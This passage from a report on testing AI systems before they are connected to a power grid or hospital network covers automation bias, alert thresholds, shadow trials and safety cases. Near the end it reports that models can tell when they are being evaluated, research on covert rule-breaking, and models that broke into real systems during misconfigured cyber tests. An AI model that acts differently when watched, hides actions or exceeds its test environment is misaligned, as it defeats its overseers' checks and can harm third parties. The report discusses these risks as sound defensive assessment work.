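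| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

The main objection is that the AI system was simulated, so the figures may not apply to a real product in a clinic. The suggestions were also wrong in 30% of the 40 later cases, which is far more often than a hospital should tolerate. That error rate may not exaggerate the problem, though, because frequent mistakes should put people on their guard, and a radiologist who sees one wrong suggestion in 100 could well be less alert.

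Another weakness is that the comparison is between wrong and right suggestions, so part of the gap may come from the right ones helping. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* avoids this problem because nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers rated scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. For very experienced readers, the figure was 19 of 30 both times. This suggests that false AI findings can make some people do worse than they would alone, but with so few readers it is weak evidence that experience gives full protection.

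### Do training and extra time help?

*Trust or Verify* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan. The doctors should have been well prepared, because all of them had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received the original recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six.

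According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, doctors given the original advice scored an average of 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the faulty advice scored 73.3%. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the 11.6-point gap across all six cases implies a gap of about 23 points on the other three. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the effect on doctors who read the errors may have been larger.

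The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the doctors would have done better alone. It was also small, used invented patients and gave one group advice that was wrong half the time. But the doctors had far more time per case than they would usually have on a busy ward, and nobody required them to use the advice. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that a training course and a rule that the doctor decides will be enough.

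### What can the reviewer check the advice against?

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that explanations from the AI don't consistently reduce automation bias, and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. CISA recommends asking for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output, but this may not make human approval reliable. In Case B, an agent that has invented a blood result can write a convincing explanation based on it.

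CISA also suggests training staff to check AI output against other sources, such as separate voltage or temperature readings. This seems more useful because the evidence doesn't pass through the AI. The hospital could display results directly from the laboratory system beside each draft order, instead of the agent's summary. In Case A, the dispatcher could run a separate study in the energy management system. That would reveal an overload the assistant had failed to report, but not a mistake in a line limit that both programs use.

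Another approach is to warn reviewers which recommendations are doubtful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial with 72 doctors trained in AI, again used six cases with errors in three of ChatGPT's recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy in benchmark tests, along with an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each case. Three language models from different families provided the ratings for the light. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

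The result is promising, but the traffic light also comes from AI. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green and the doctor might check even less carefully. An assessor should include cases like this when testing such a warning.

### How many alerts can staff check?

Reviewers also need time, and false alarms can use up most of it. Suppose the agent in Case B screens 1,000 patients, 20 of whom (2%) have sepsis. It catches 80% of patients with sepsis (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 90% of those without it (its specificity). It flags 16 of the 20 patients with sepsis and misses four. It also flags 10% of the other 980 patients, which adds 98 false alarms. Staff receive 114 alerts, of which 16, or 14%, are correct. That percentage is slightly higher than it was for the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan.

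If each alert takes ten minutes to check, staff spend 19 hours on the 114 alerts, including more than 16 hours on patients who don't have sepsis. They also learn that alerts are usually wrong. A nurse who dismissed every alert unread would be right 86% of the time but would miss all 16 patients the agent had found. CISA warns that false alarms increase operators' mental load and distract them, which can lead to further mistakes.

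The hospital can reduce alerts by raising the score that triggers one, but the agent will miss more patients. The table uses invented accuracy figures to show how this might work for the same 1,000 patients.

| Alert threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Alerts | Correct alerts | Patients missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 80% | 214 | 18 (8%) | 2 |
| Medium | 80% | 90% | 114 | 16 (14%) | 4 |
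| High | 60% | 97% | 41 | 12 (29%) | 8 |

Moving from the medium threshold to the high one removes 69 false alarms, but the agent misses four more patients. For a hospital that cares most about missed sepsis, the low threshold is best if staff can check every alert. If they have time to check only 50 and take them in no particular order, they would find about four patients with sepsis at the low threshold, seven at the medium one and all 12 at the high one. Showing the highest scores first would make the lower thresholds more useful, but the hospital would still have to know how many alerts its staff can check before it chooses a threshold.

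If the agent also drafts antibiotic orders for every patient it flags, doctors have to reject 98 drafts for patients without sepsis. If they mistakenly sign one in ten of these, about ten patients will receive antibiotics for an infection they may not have.

A more accurate agent would produce fewer bad drafts, but doctors might become worse at spotting them. When 99 drafts in 100 are right, a doctor gets little practice at rejecting bad ones and has good reason to expect the next draft to be fine.

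### Evidence that people and alerts can work together

The best evidence in favour of human review in Case B comes from TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert that prompts a clinician to confirm or dismiss its warning. Adams, Henry and colleagues (2022) studied it in *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis*. TREWS monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals, and the researchers focused on 6,877 with sepsis whom it had flagged before they received antibiotics.

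Patients were less likely to die in hospital when a clinician confirmed their alert within three hours than when nobody did. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. Patients with prompt confirmation also had less organ failure and shorter stays.

However, the researchers did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response. Clinicians may have responded faster on well-staffed wards, where patients would have done better anyway, or when sepsis was easier to recognise and treat. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were, but they couldn't adjust for everything that influenced the response. They also compared only patients in hospitals that used TREWS, so the 3.3-point difference is not an estimate of what a hospital gains by installing it.

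The analysis also leaves out the problems that false alarms cause, because it covers only patients who had sepsis. It still gives the hospital in Case B a good reason to measure how quickly clinicians respond, since even an accurate alert may do little good if the response takes four hours.

### Will staff keep the skills they need?

A reviewer can lose the ability to judge an AI's work if the AI does most of it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) looked for this effect at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. The AI was on or off depending on the date, so doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

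The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (plausible range 1.6 to 10.5).

The main objection is that a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. The later patients were slightly younger and more of them were men. The link remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but something else may have changed too. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. The researchers later called the work "hypothesis-generating".

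A larger Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. Neither group's before-and-after difference was statistically significant, although some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last period.

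The two results may be compatible. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the researchers retested them, while the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once doctors stop using AI. If so, the Polish result is more relevant to Case B, because nurses would use the agent almost every day and then have to manage without it during an outage.

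Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that some change in skills is acceptable. When AI reliably takes over part of a task, doctors can give more attention to the rest. The danger is that an institution lets staff lose the skills they need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate records of how well staff perform with and without it.

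### Can the reviewer say no?

The doctors in the experiments could ignore the AI without having to justify it to a manager. On a ward, rejecting the AI's draft may be harder than accepting it. A doctor who has to write a reason for rejecting a draft but can sign it with a single click has an incentive to sign. Dratsch suggests, in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, that people who feel accountable for their own decisions are less prone to automation bias. But accountability can also make a dispatcher more likely to follow the assistant, if she expects to be blamed for ignoring it but not for following it.

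The operator should make refusing a recommendation as easy as approving it and let staff refuse without a supervisor's permission. It also has to keep the fallback ready, because a dispatcher who rejects a recommendation in Case A still has an overloaded line.

The experiments above all involved medical staff, so they are only indirect evidence about dispatchers. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, describe human oversight as crucial but note that US transmission control centres process data from hundreds of thousands of substations every few seconds. The company in Case A needs to test whether its own dispatchers can provide that oversight at that pace.

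### Testing the reviewers

An assessor can test reviewers by planting errors in the AI's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. In Case B, doctors could review 300 draft orders in a copy of the health record, 20 of them with planted mistakes such as an invented blood result, a missed allergy or the wrong patient's notes. The doctors should know that a test may contain errors, but not how many or where. Some sessions should be at night, and the doctors should have a normal shift's workload during the test, because a doctor with nothing else to do will probably catch more errors.

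The scoring has to separate automation bias from ordinary mistakes. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation study in breast imaging, counted a response as biased only if it matched the AI's wrong suggestion. The hospital should also count how many good drafts doctors reject, since a doctor who rejected every draft would catch every error.

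Planting 20 errors gives only a rough estimate of how often the doctors miss them. Even if the doctors catch all 20, they could plausibly miss up to about 14% of such errors in the long run. Bringing that figure below 5% would take about 60 planted errors, all caught.

The company in Case A can use the catch rate to estimate how much protection approval provides. Suppose the assistant makes 30 unsafe recommendations in every 1,000. If dispatchers catch 80% of planted errors, about six unsafe recommendations will get through. If they catch 40%, about 18 will. The company should use the measured rate in its assessment, even if its procedures are based on dispatchers checking everything.

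The assessor should also record how long each decision takes and which information the reviewer opens. If it takes 40 seconds to look up a patient's allergies and latest blood results, a doctor who signs after six seconds hasn't checked them. In Case A, the times will show whether dispatchers can finish their checks before they have to relieve an overloaded line.

Finally, the operator has to test whether staff can still do the work without the AI, starting before connection so that it has a baseline for later results. Real cases may not reveal a decline soon enough. The hospital in Case B treats 400 patients with sepsis a year, or about 100 a quarter, so it couldn't distinguish a six-point fall in prompt recognition from chance by comparing one quarter with the next. It could get an earlier warning by testing nurses on similar simulated patients every few months, with the agent switched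 off, alongside its rehearsals of the fallback.

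## Which tests are enough to allow connection?

No single test can justify connecting an AI system to a grid or a hospital network. A good benchmark score only justifies further testing. Tests on old records can't hurt anyone, but they reveal little about how the system will behave in live use, where its mistakes can cause harm. Operators therefore need to test in stages, starting where a failure does no damage, and to decide before each stage which results would make them stop.

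CISA recommends starting on infrastructure built for testing, then using more realistic systems outside production, and only then moving to production. The table divides the work into six stages.

| Stage | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal | Result that should stop progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past local data | Errors on the operator's own lines or patients | What would have happened if staff had followed the AI's advice | A score below the pass mark, overall or in a dangerous group such as storms |
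| Simulator or digital twin | The consequences of the AI's actions, including in rare emergencies | Errors in the simulator itself | An unsafe command that gets past the safety filter |
| Real hardware off the live network | Delays, incompatible formats, unexpected behaviour by devices | How staff and the full network respond | A device that does something the simulator didn't predict |
| Shadow trial | Accuracy on live data, number of alerts | Whether staff act on the output, and whether that helps | A large fall in accuracy, or more alerts than staff can check |
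| Limited live use | How people use the system, early signs of harm | Rare failures | Harmful output that staff accept, or a fallback that doesn't work |
| Wider authority | Whether the system can work with less supervision | Failures that take years to appear | Harmful actions that only a person's approval had been preventing |

### From old records to real equipment

In Case A, the company's records show how the grid behaved after dispatchers' decisions. If the assistant recommends a different shift in generation, the records can't show whether it would have worked. A digital twin, a simulator that engineers keep matched to the company's network, can estimate whether it would have.

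The company should test the twin before it tests the assistant. It can enter the readings from a real disturbance into the twin and compare the results with what happened. If the twin calculates a flow of 395 megawatts on a line that carried 430, engineers have to correct it before they can rely on it to test the assistant.

CISA suggests simple simulations for early tests, because staff can repeat them quickly, and virtual controllers for tests where physical effects don't matter. It also warns against exposing production data in test systems. A hospital would therefore test its agent on invented patient records where it can, and protect any real records as carefully as in the live system.

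The next stage connects real devices to a simulator that sends them artificial readings, an arrangement called hardware in the loop. Suppose the hospital in Case B sets up a spare dispensing cabinet in a laboratory. The integration software sends an order, gets no reply for ten seconds and sends it again, and the cabinet releases two doses. This fault would not appear in a simulator programmed to reply instantly.

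NLR, a US energy laboratory, follows a similar order in a project on local power networks. It is building attack-detection software, a hardware testbed and an environment for attacking AI models, and has left testing the software on hardware for a second phase. An assistant that only gives advice needs less hardware testing, but the company in Case A should complete that testing before the assistant can send any command.

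### What the Mjölnir testbed measures

In April 2026, the US Department of Energy and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched a testbed called Mjölnir for attacking AI models before utilities rely on them. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload models that support energy operations, planning or grid management, then run attacks that try to manipulate a model's behaviour or extract private information from it.

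Edwards (2026), in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*, describes a testbed that measures how likely a model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely and how likely it is to expose sensitive data. It also measures how likely the model is to degrade when something fails or an attacker has compromised it.

A utility can run the same attacks on every model and compare how robust they are. Suppose two demand forecasts are equally accurate on ordinary days, but a small false change in the temperature readings shifts one by 1% and the other by 8%. The utility has a good reason to choose the first, but it still has to work out whether its grid could cope with a 1% error.

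Mjölnir seems most useful for comparing models rather than deciding whether to connect one, since a robust model with too much access would still be dangerous. The utility must also upload a copy of the model, which a vendor that sells only a cloud service may refuse to provide.

### A silent trial that exposed a file-format problem

The best argument for a shadow trial, or silent trial, comes from the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. In *The silent trial* (2022), Kwong, Erdman and colleagues tested a model that uses ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. From August to December 2020, doctors treated patients as usual while a separate team recorded the model's predictions, which the doctors couldn't see.

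| Test | Kidneys | AUC | Obstructed kidneys found | Other kidneys correctly cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth of the original data | About 330 | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 523 | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial data, adjusted for age and side | 523 | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| Same trial data, also with images in the original format | 523 | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 711 | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

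In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. A hospital that checked only how many obstructions the model found would have seen a perfect score, although the model was no better than guessing.

The researchers first suspected differences between the patients, because the new ones were younger and more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Adjusting for these differences barely helped. The main cause was the image file format. The original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs, and when the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.85. The earlier test could not have revealed the problem because its images came from the same collection as the training images.

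The researchers had found that repair by experimenting on the trial data, so it was not enough to justify using the model. They retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial on new ones. The model did well, although it still wrongly flagged nearly half of the kidneys without an obstruction. The second trial is strong evidence that the repair worked, but weaker evidence of how many obstructions the model would miss, because only 28 of the 202 patients had one.

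### How long should a shadow trial last?

According to *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, the length of a silent trial depends on how often the outcome occurs and how far ahead the model predicts it. In *P-WIN deployment*, Tweedy, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran a 90-day silent trial in a children's intensive care unit in Philadelphia. Their model estimated every 30 minutes whether a patient would soon deteriorate critically, for example by needing resuscitation.

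The unit treated 1,005 patients during the trial, but the analysis included only 99 deteriorations. The model detected 73% of them at least an hour ahead, compared with 80% in a test on older records. With so few events, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 81%, so the model may not have become less accurate. The trial was long enough to show that the model detected more deteriorations than the unit's existing warning tool (39%) and the staff's regular risk meetings (23%).

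The trial also showed that only 4% of the model's alerts were followed by a deterioration event within a day. The unit could learn this without interrupting nurses. A version with 12 inputs instead of 550 detected 69% of events with about the same number of alerts, and a hospital might prefer it because it has fewer inputs that could go missing.

Some changes take longer to appear. *From prediction to practice* describes a 13-month silent test of a model that predicted missed scan appointments. The model's AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.61, partly because the kinds of appointment had changed. A grid trial should probably cover at least one winter and one summer.

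Language models can also do worse on live records. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that finds side effects of cancer treatment in doctors' notes. Its F1 score, where 1 is perfect, combines the share of real cases it found with the share of its flagged cases that were right. The agent scored 0.92 on past notes but 0.72 to 0.79 on 884 new notes in a three-month silent trial. The trial score also covered other judgements, such as the cause of a side effect, so the comparison is not exact.

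Accuracy doesn't always fall when a system moves from past records to new patients. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines a sepsis score with a language model that reads notes, much like the agent in Case B. On past records from San Diego, the system found 72.1% of sepsis cases, and 52.9% of its alerts were correct. On 754 new emergency visits over six weeks, the figures were 70.8% and 58.2%.

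The most useful check in a silent trial is to compare the AI's output with what clinicians found in the patients, but many published trials leave it out. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* examined 75 trials and found that most reported technical scores, while far fewer made this comparison. It also found no formal guidelines for such trials. In Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), co-author Melissa McCradden says she would like silent trials to become mandatory. She leads a project that is writing guidance on them and also worked on the Toronto trial.

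Shadow trials are harder to run for agents because an agent's next step depends on the result of its last one. If the hospital in Case B records the agent's request for a blood test but doesn't run the test, the trial can't show what the agent would have done with the result. The hospital can test such sequences in a simulated record.

The hospital also has to decide what to do if the silent agent flags a patient whom staff have missed. Withholding the flag would protect the experiment but put the patient at risk. A clinician outside the ward team could review the most urgent flags every hour and step in when necessary. The hospital would record each intervention and account for it in the results.

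### Why PJM stopped projects that had tested well

PJM's experience shows that a model can pass its technical tests and still not be worth connecting. In 2019 the grid operator set up a machine-learning team of volunteers who had other jobs, and some of its projects took years. The table shows the four projects that Walter and colleagues described in addition to the power-exchange forecast that nobody could maintain and the model that read maintenance requests.

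| Project | Result of the tests | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Finding unusual bids in a financial market | Found bids that differed from the rest | Staff had no procedure for acting on them, and changes in the data broke the displays |
| Finding unusual demand at points on the grid | Showed a storm moving across an area | PJM ended the project because the results didn't tell staff what to do |
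| Planning which consumers to cut off in an emergency | Passed its validation tests | PJM staff suggested that an operator would still have to check each plan |
| Answering questions about PJM's manuals | Imperfect but useful in a pilot of several months | PJM saw potential for saving staff time |

The emergency planning project followed a 2022 storm during which 16 parts of the transmission system were out of service. PJM's usual tools deal with one problem at a time, so a method that handles several at once would clearly be useful. But one storm is little evidence for trusting it without supervision.

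Walter and colleagues give few accuracy figures, so their account is better evidence about organisations than about models. It suggests that an operator should decide before the first stage what staff will do differently when they see the output. If nobody knows, a shadow trial is not worth running.

### Limited live use and wider authority

A shadow trial can't show how people will respond to the AI, so someone eventually has to use it. For agents, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot with explicit human approval, limited privileges and a fallback that staff have already tested. In Case B, the hospital might start with flags on one ward during the day, when extra doctors are available.

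*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports on a language model that gave clinicians advice inside the patient record at 16 Kenyan clinics. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 records and judged that the treatment advice followed local guidelines in 99% of them. Yet they found actively harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and 67 of these recommendations appeared in the final record. This suggests that tests at this stage should look for harmful advice as well as measure adherence to guidelines.

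A hospital that measured only agreement with guidelines would have approved this system. The reviewers also found 118 encounters in which a risk in the clinician's first notes was gone from the final record, so the advice may have prevented about as much harm as it introduced. The clinics would need a comparison group to find out whether patients were better off.

Popularity is weaker evidence that a system is safe. In a one-month pilot of the assistant Griot describes, 64% of 28 doctors used it every day, which shows that they found it convenient but not that its answers were safe.

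Before giving an AI wider authority, the operator should examine the unsafe actions that people prevented. Suppose dispatchers in Case A approve 970 of the assistant's recommendations and reject 30 as unsafe, and nothing goes wrong on the grid. An assistant acting alone would have sent all 30 unsafe commands, and only the safety filter could have stopped them. Those 30 therefore count as failures when the company considers letting the assistant act alone, even though they caused no harm.

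The 970 approvals need checking too. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* points out that close agreement between users and an AI may reflect overreliance as well as good judgement. Engineers who don't know what the dispatchers decided could review a sample. If the results are good, the company might let the assistant act alone on small shifts that dispatchers can easily reverse, and test each further step separately.

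### How many trials support a claim?

Suppose the hospital wants to claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the agent's draft orders are dangerous. It tests the agent on n independent cases and finds no dangerous drafts. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the hospital needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

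n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.001, n has to be at least 2,995. A convenient approximation is 3 / p.

A single failure makes the claim harder to support. The hospital then has to consider the chance of seeing either no failures or one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

For p = 0.001, this requires about 4,740 cases. The last column of the table assumes that the agent drafts orders for 12 patients a day and makes no dangerous mistakes.

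| Claim about the failure rate | Cases needed with no failures | Cases needed with one failure | Length of a shadow trial with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | About 470 | 25 days |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 4,740 | About 8 months |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 47,400 | Almost 7 years |

Confidence of 95% means that an agent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or worse would get through 2,995 cases without a failure at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the agent has a 95% chance of being safe. The hospital should choose the number of cases and define a dangerous draft before testing starts, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a good result by luck. If the hospital repairs the agent after a failure, it has a different system and has to start counting again.

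Testing alone can't support the strongest claims, because few hospitals would wait seven years and the vendor would have replaced the model long before then. For the most serious harms, an operator has to rely partly on limits such as a safety filter, whose behaviour it can verify more directly.

### When thousands of cases count as a few hundred

The formula assumes that the cases are independent, which they often aren't. The 523 kidneys in Toronto's first silent trial came from only 150 patients, many of whom had several scans. If a model misreads one scan of a child's kidney, it may well misread the next scan of the same kidney.

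Statisticians often allow for this with an effective sample size, n / (1 + (m − 1)r). Here, n is the total number of cases, m is the number in each group, and r is how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Suppose the company in Case A tests 3,000 overloads, 30 from each of 100 days, and r is 0.5. The effective number of cases is 3,000 / (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 194. Even with no failures, the company could claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.5%.

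Simulated cases have a similar weakness. If the simulator has the wrong limit for a power line, running it 30,000 times will repeat the same error.

Random tests also give the company little evidence about rare emergencies, when a mistake could do the most damage. If 1% of the company's overloads happen in severe storms, a random set of 2,995 will include about 30 storm cases. If the assistant handled all 30 without failing, the company could claim only that it fails in fewer than about 9.5% of storm cases.

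Targeted stress tests can reduce the number of test cases needed. If the assistant handles 299 varied storm cases without a failure, the company can claim a failure rate below 1% in storms. If storms make up 1% of all cases, a random sample would need about 29,900 cases to include that many storms.

Stormbreaker, an extension of Mjölnir for language models and agents, supports this kind of test. The Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two methods. In limit discovery, testers make a scenario harder until the model fails. In configuration transfer, they change one or more components, such as the prompt or the tools, and measure the effect.

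For Case A, testers could start with one line out of service, then remove a second and a third. If the assistant becomes unreliable with three lines out, the company could leave a margin by approving it for use with no more than one line out. But stress tests can't cover emergencies that nobody thought to include, and simulated storms may be easier to handle than real ones.

### Models that recognise a test

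Some language models can detect when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and others from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. Newer models may be better at this.

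Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence that awareness of being tested can make models less likely to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The researchers built their scenarios to provoke such actions, so the result doesn't show how often models would take them in a control room.

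The problem of systems recognising tests hardly applies to a demand-forecasting model, which has no concept of a test. For agents, a convincing test needs realistic names, routine tasks and the usual number of irrelevant messages. A shadow trial is better still because it uses real data, though an agent might recognise the trial from the fact that nobody ever signs its drafts.

The operator can also compare the agent's logs before and after connection. Suppose the agent in Case B opened an average of four records per patient in tests but opens nine on the ward. The reason may be harmless, such as patients with longer histories, but the hospital should still suspend the agent's access until it knows the reason, because the test results may no longer describe what the agent does.

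### Tests that cause harm

A test can do damage if its environment is less isolated than the testers believe. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models meant to attack only simulated targets had broken into real organisations' systems during misconfigured cyber evaluations.

Operators face the same danger when they ask an agent to find a network route to a power station or a pharmacy. Before the agent starts, a person should try to reach the internet and the live network from the test environment, using every account the agent will have. Passwords in the test environment should not work anywhere else. Someone also has to watch the test and be able to cut the connection, because an agent left unattended overnight can do a lot.

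Less dramatic tests can also cause harm. An agent in a shadow trial can slow down the health record system by requesting data for every patient every few minutes. A planted error in a reviewer test could reach a real patient if a doctor signs it in the wrong window. Before each stage, the operator should list the harms the test could cause, as it would for the AI system itself.

### Turning the results into a safety case

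After testing, the operator may have thousands of results, and someone has to explain why they justify connecting the system. A safety case can provide that explanation. It is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use under stated conditions. It divides the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. Railways and the nuclear industry have used safety cases for decades.

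In Case A, the main claim might be that dispatchers can use the assistant's recommendations on the tested lines without raising the risk of a cascading outage. The table shows part of the argument.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant rarely recommends an unsafe shift | 2,995 varied cases with no failures, plus separate storm tests | Many cases came from the same few days |
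| Dispatchers catch most unsafe recommendations | Tests with planted errors | The tests took place on quiet shifts |
| The assistant can't send commands | The map of its access, and testers' failed attempts to find a route | A vendor's account was missing from the map |
| Dispatchers can manage without it | Timed drills with conventional software | The night team was too slow |

The last column matters because the people who write a safety case usually want the project to go ahead. A reviewer from outside the project should try to prove each claim wrong and have the power to delay connection.

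The reviewer should also check how the claims combine, because a case that confuses the assistant may also confuse the dispatcher. If the assistant makes an unsafe recommendation in 1 of 1,000 cases and dispatchers miss 20% of unsafe recommendations in testing, then 1 in 5,000 cases would result in a missed unsafe recommendation if the two kinds of error were independent. The rate would be 1 in 1,000 if dispatchers missed every case that the assistant got wrong.

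Tests can't cover every possible failure, so a safety case that depends on predicting them all is a bad one. Limits on what the system can access and control work even against failures nobody has imagined, and so does a fallback that staff can start without knowing what went wrong.

This answer is weaker when an unforeseen failure could cause irreversible harm before anyone responds. An assistant that controlled generation directly might start a cascading outage within minutes through a sequence of commands that the filter allowed. If the company can't limit the damage from such a failure, it should not grant the assistant wider authority, even if the assistant has passed every test.

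The operator can also estimate how much it has failed to foresee by recording every type of failure missing from its original list of hazards. If it finds six new types in the first month of the shadow trial, two in the second and none in the next four, it has some reason to think it has already found the common ones. If it is still finding a new type every week, it should extend the trial, even if the assistant's average score is above the pass mark.

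## What do the rules require, and when must the assessment be repeated?

An operator with a convincing safety case still has to check which laws apply. As of December 2026, no single law in the EU or the US requires every part of a pre-connection assessment. Each binding rule covers one part, such as control-centre security or medical device safety, and much of the AI-specific guidance is voluntary.

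| Rule or guidance | Whom it affects | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Vendors and users of some AI in electricity supply and most AI in medical devices | Binding from December 2027 (electricity) and August 2028 (medical devices) |
| US medical device law | Companies whose software counts as a device | Binding now, though the FDA's guidance on what counts is not |
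| US certification rules for health records | Developers of certified records | Binding, but the AI disclosure duties end on 28 December |
| Joint Commission guidance on AI | US hospitals | Voluntary |
| NERC security standards | Companies that own or run the US bulk power system | Binding now |
| NIST profile for critical infrastructure | Any infrastructure operator | In preparation, and voluntary when finished |
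| CISA guidance on AI in OT and on agents | Any infrastructure operator | Voluntary |

An operator can ignore voluntary guidance without breaking the law. But an insurer may ask about it, and after an accident a court may use it to judge whether the operator took reasonable care.

### When does AI count as high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describes two ways a system can qualify as high-risk. It can have a listed sensitive use, such as being a safety component in electricity supply. It can also be a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent body's approval before sale.

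For electricity, McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* lists three conditions from the draft for an AI system to be high-risk. The AI must be a safety component, its purpose must concern the management and operation of the supply, and the company using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The Commission treats software that looks for anomalies in grid stability as high-risk, but not software that forecasts demand to help optimise the grid if other systems handle safety.

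The assistant in Case A falls between these examples. Its vendor could call it an optimisation tool, but its job is to relieve overloads that could damage equipment or start a blackout. The draft also predates *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which changed the definition of a safety component in July 2026. The new definition excludes tools used only for non-safety purposes such as optimisation or convenience, but includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety.

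A bad recommendation from the assistant could endanger people if a dispatcher accepted it. To argue that the dispatcher's check prevents this harm, the company would need evidence that dispatchers catch bad advice. It is safer to plan for high-risk status. Lewis Silkin's *EU AI Act guidance on classifying high risk AI systems* (2026) points out that the draft guidelines are not binding and may change before adoption, so they can't settle the question.

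Case B is clearer, because a sepsis agent sold in the EU would almost certainly be high-risk. EU medical device law normally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, and devices in those classes need approval from an independent organisation called a notified body.

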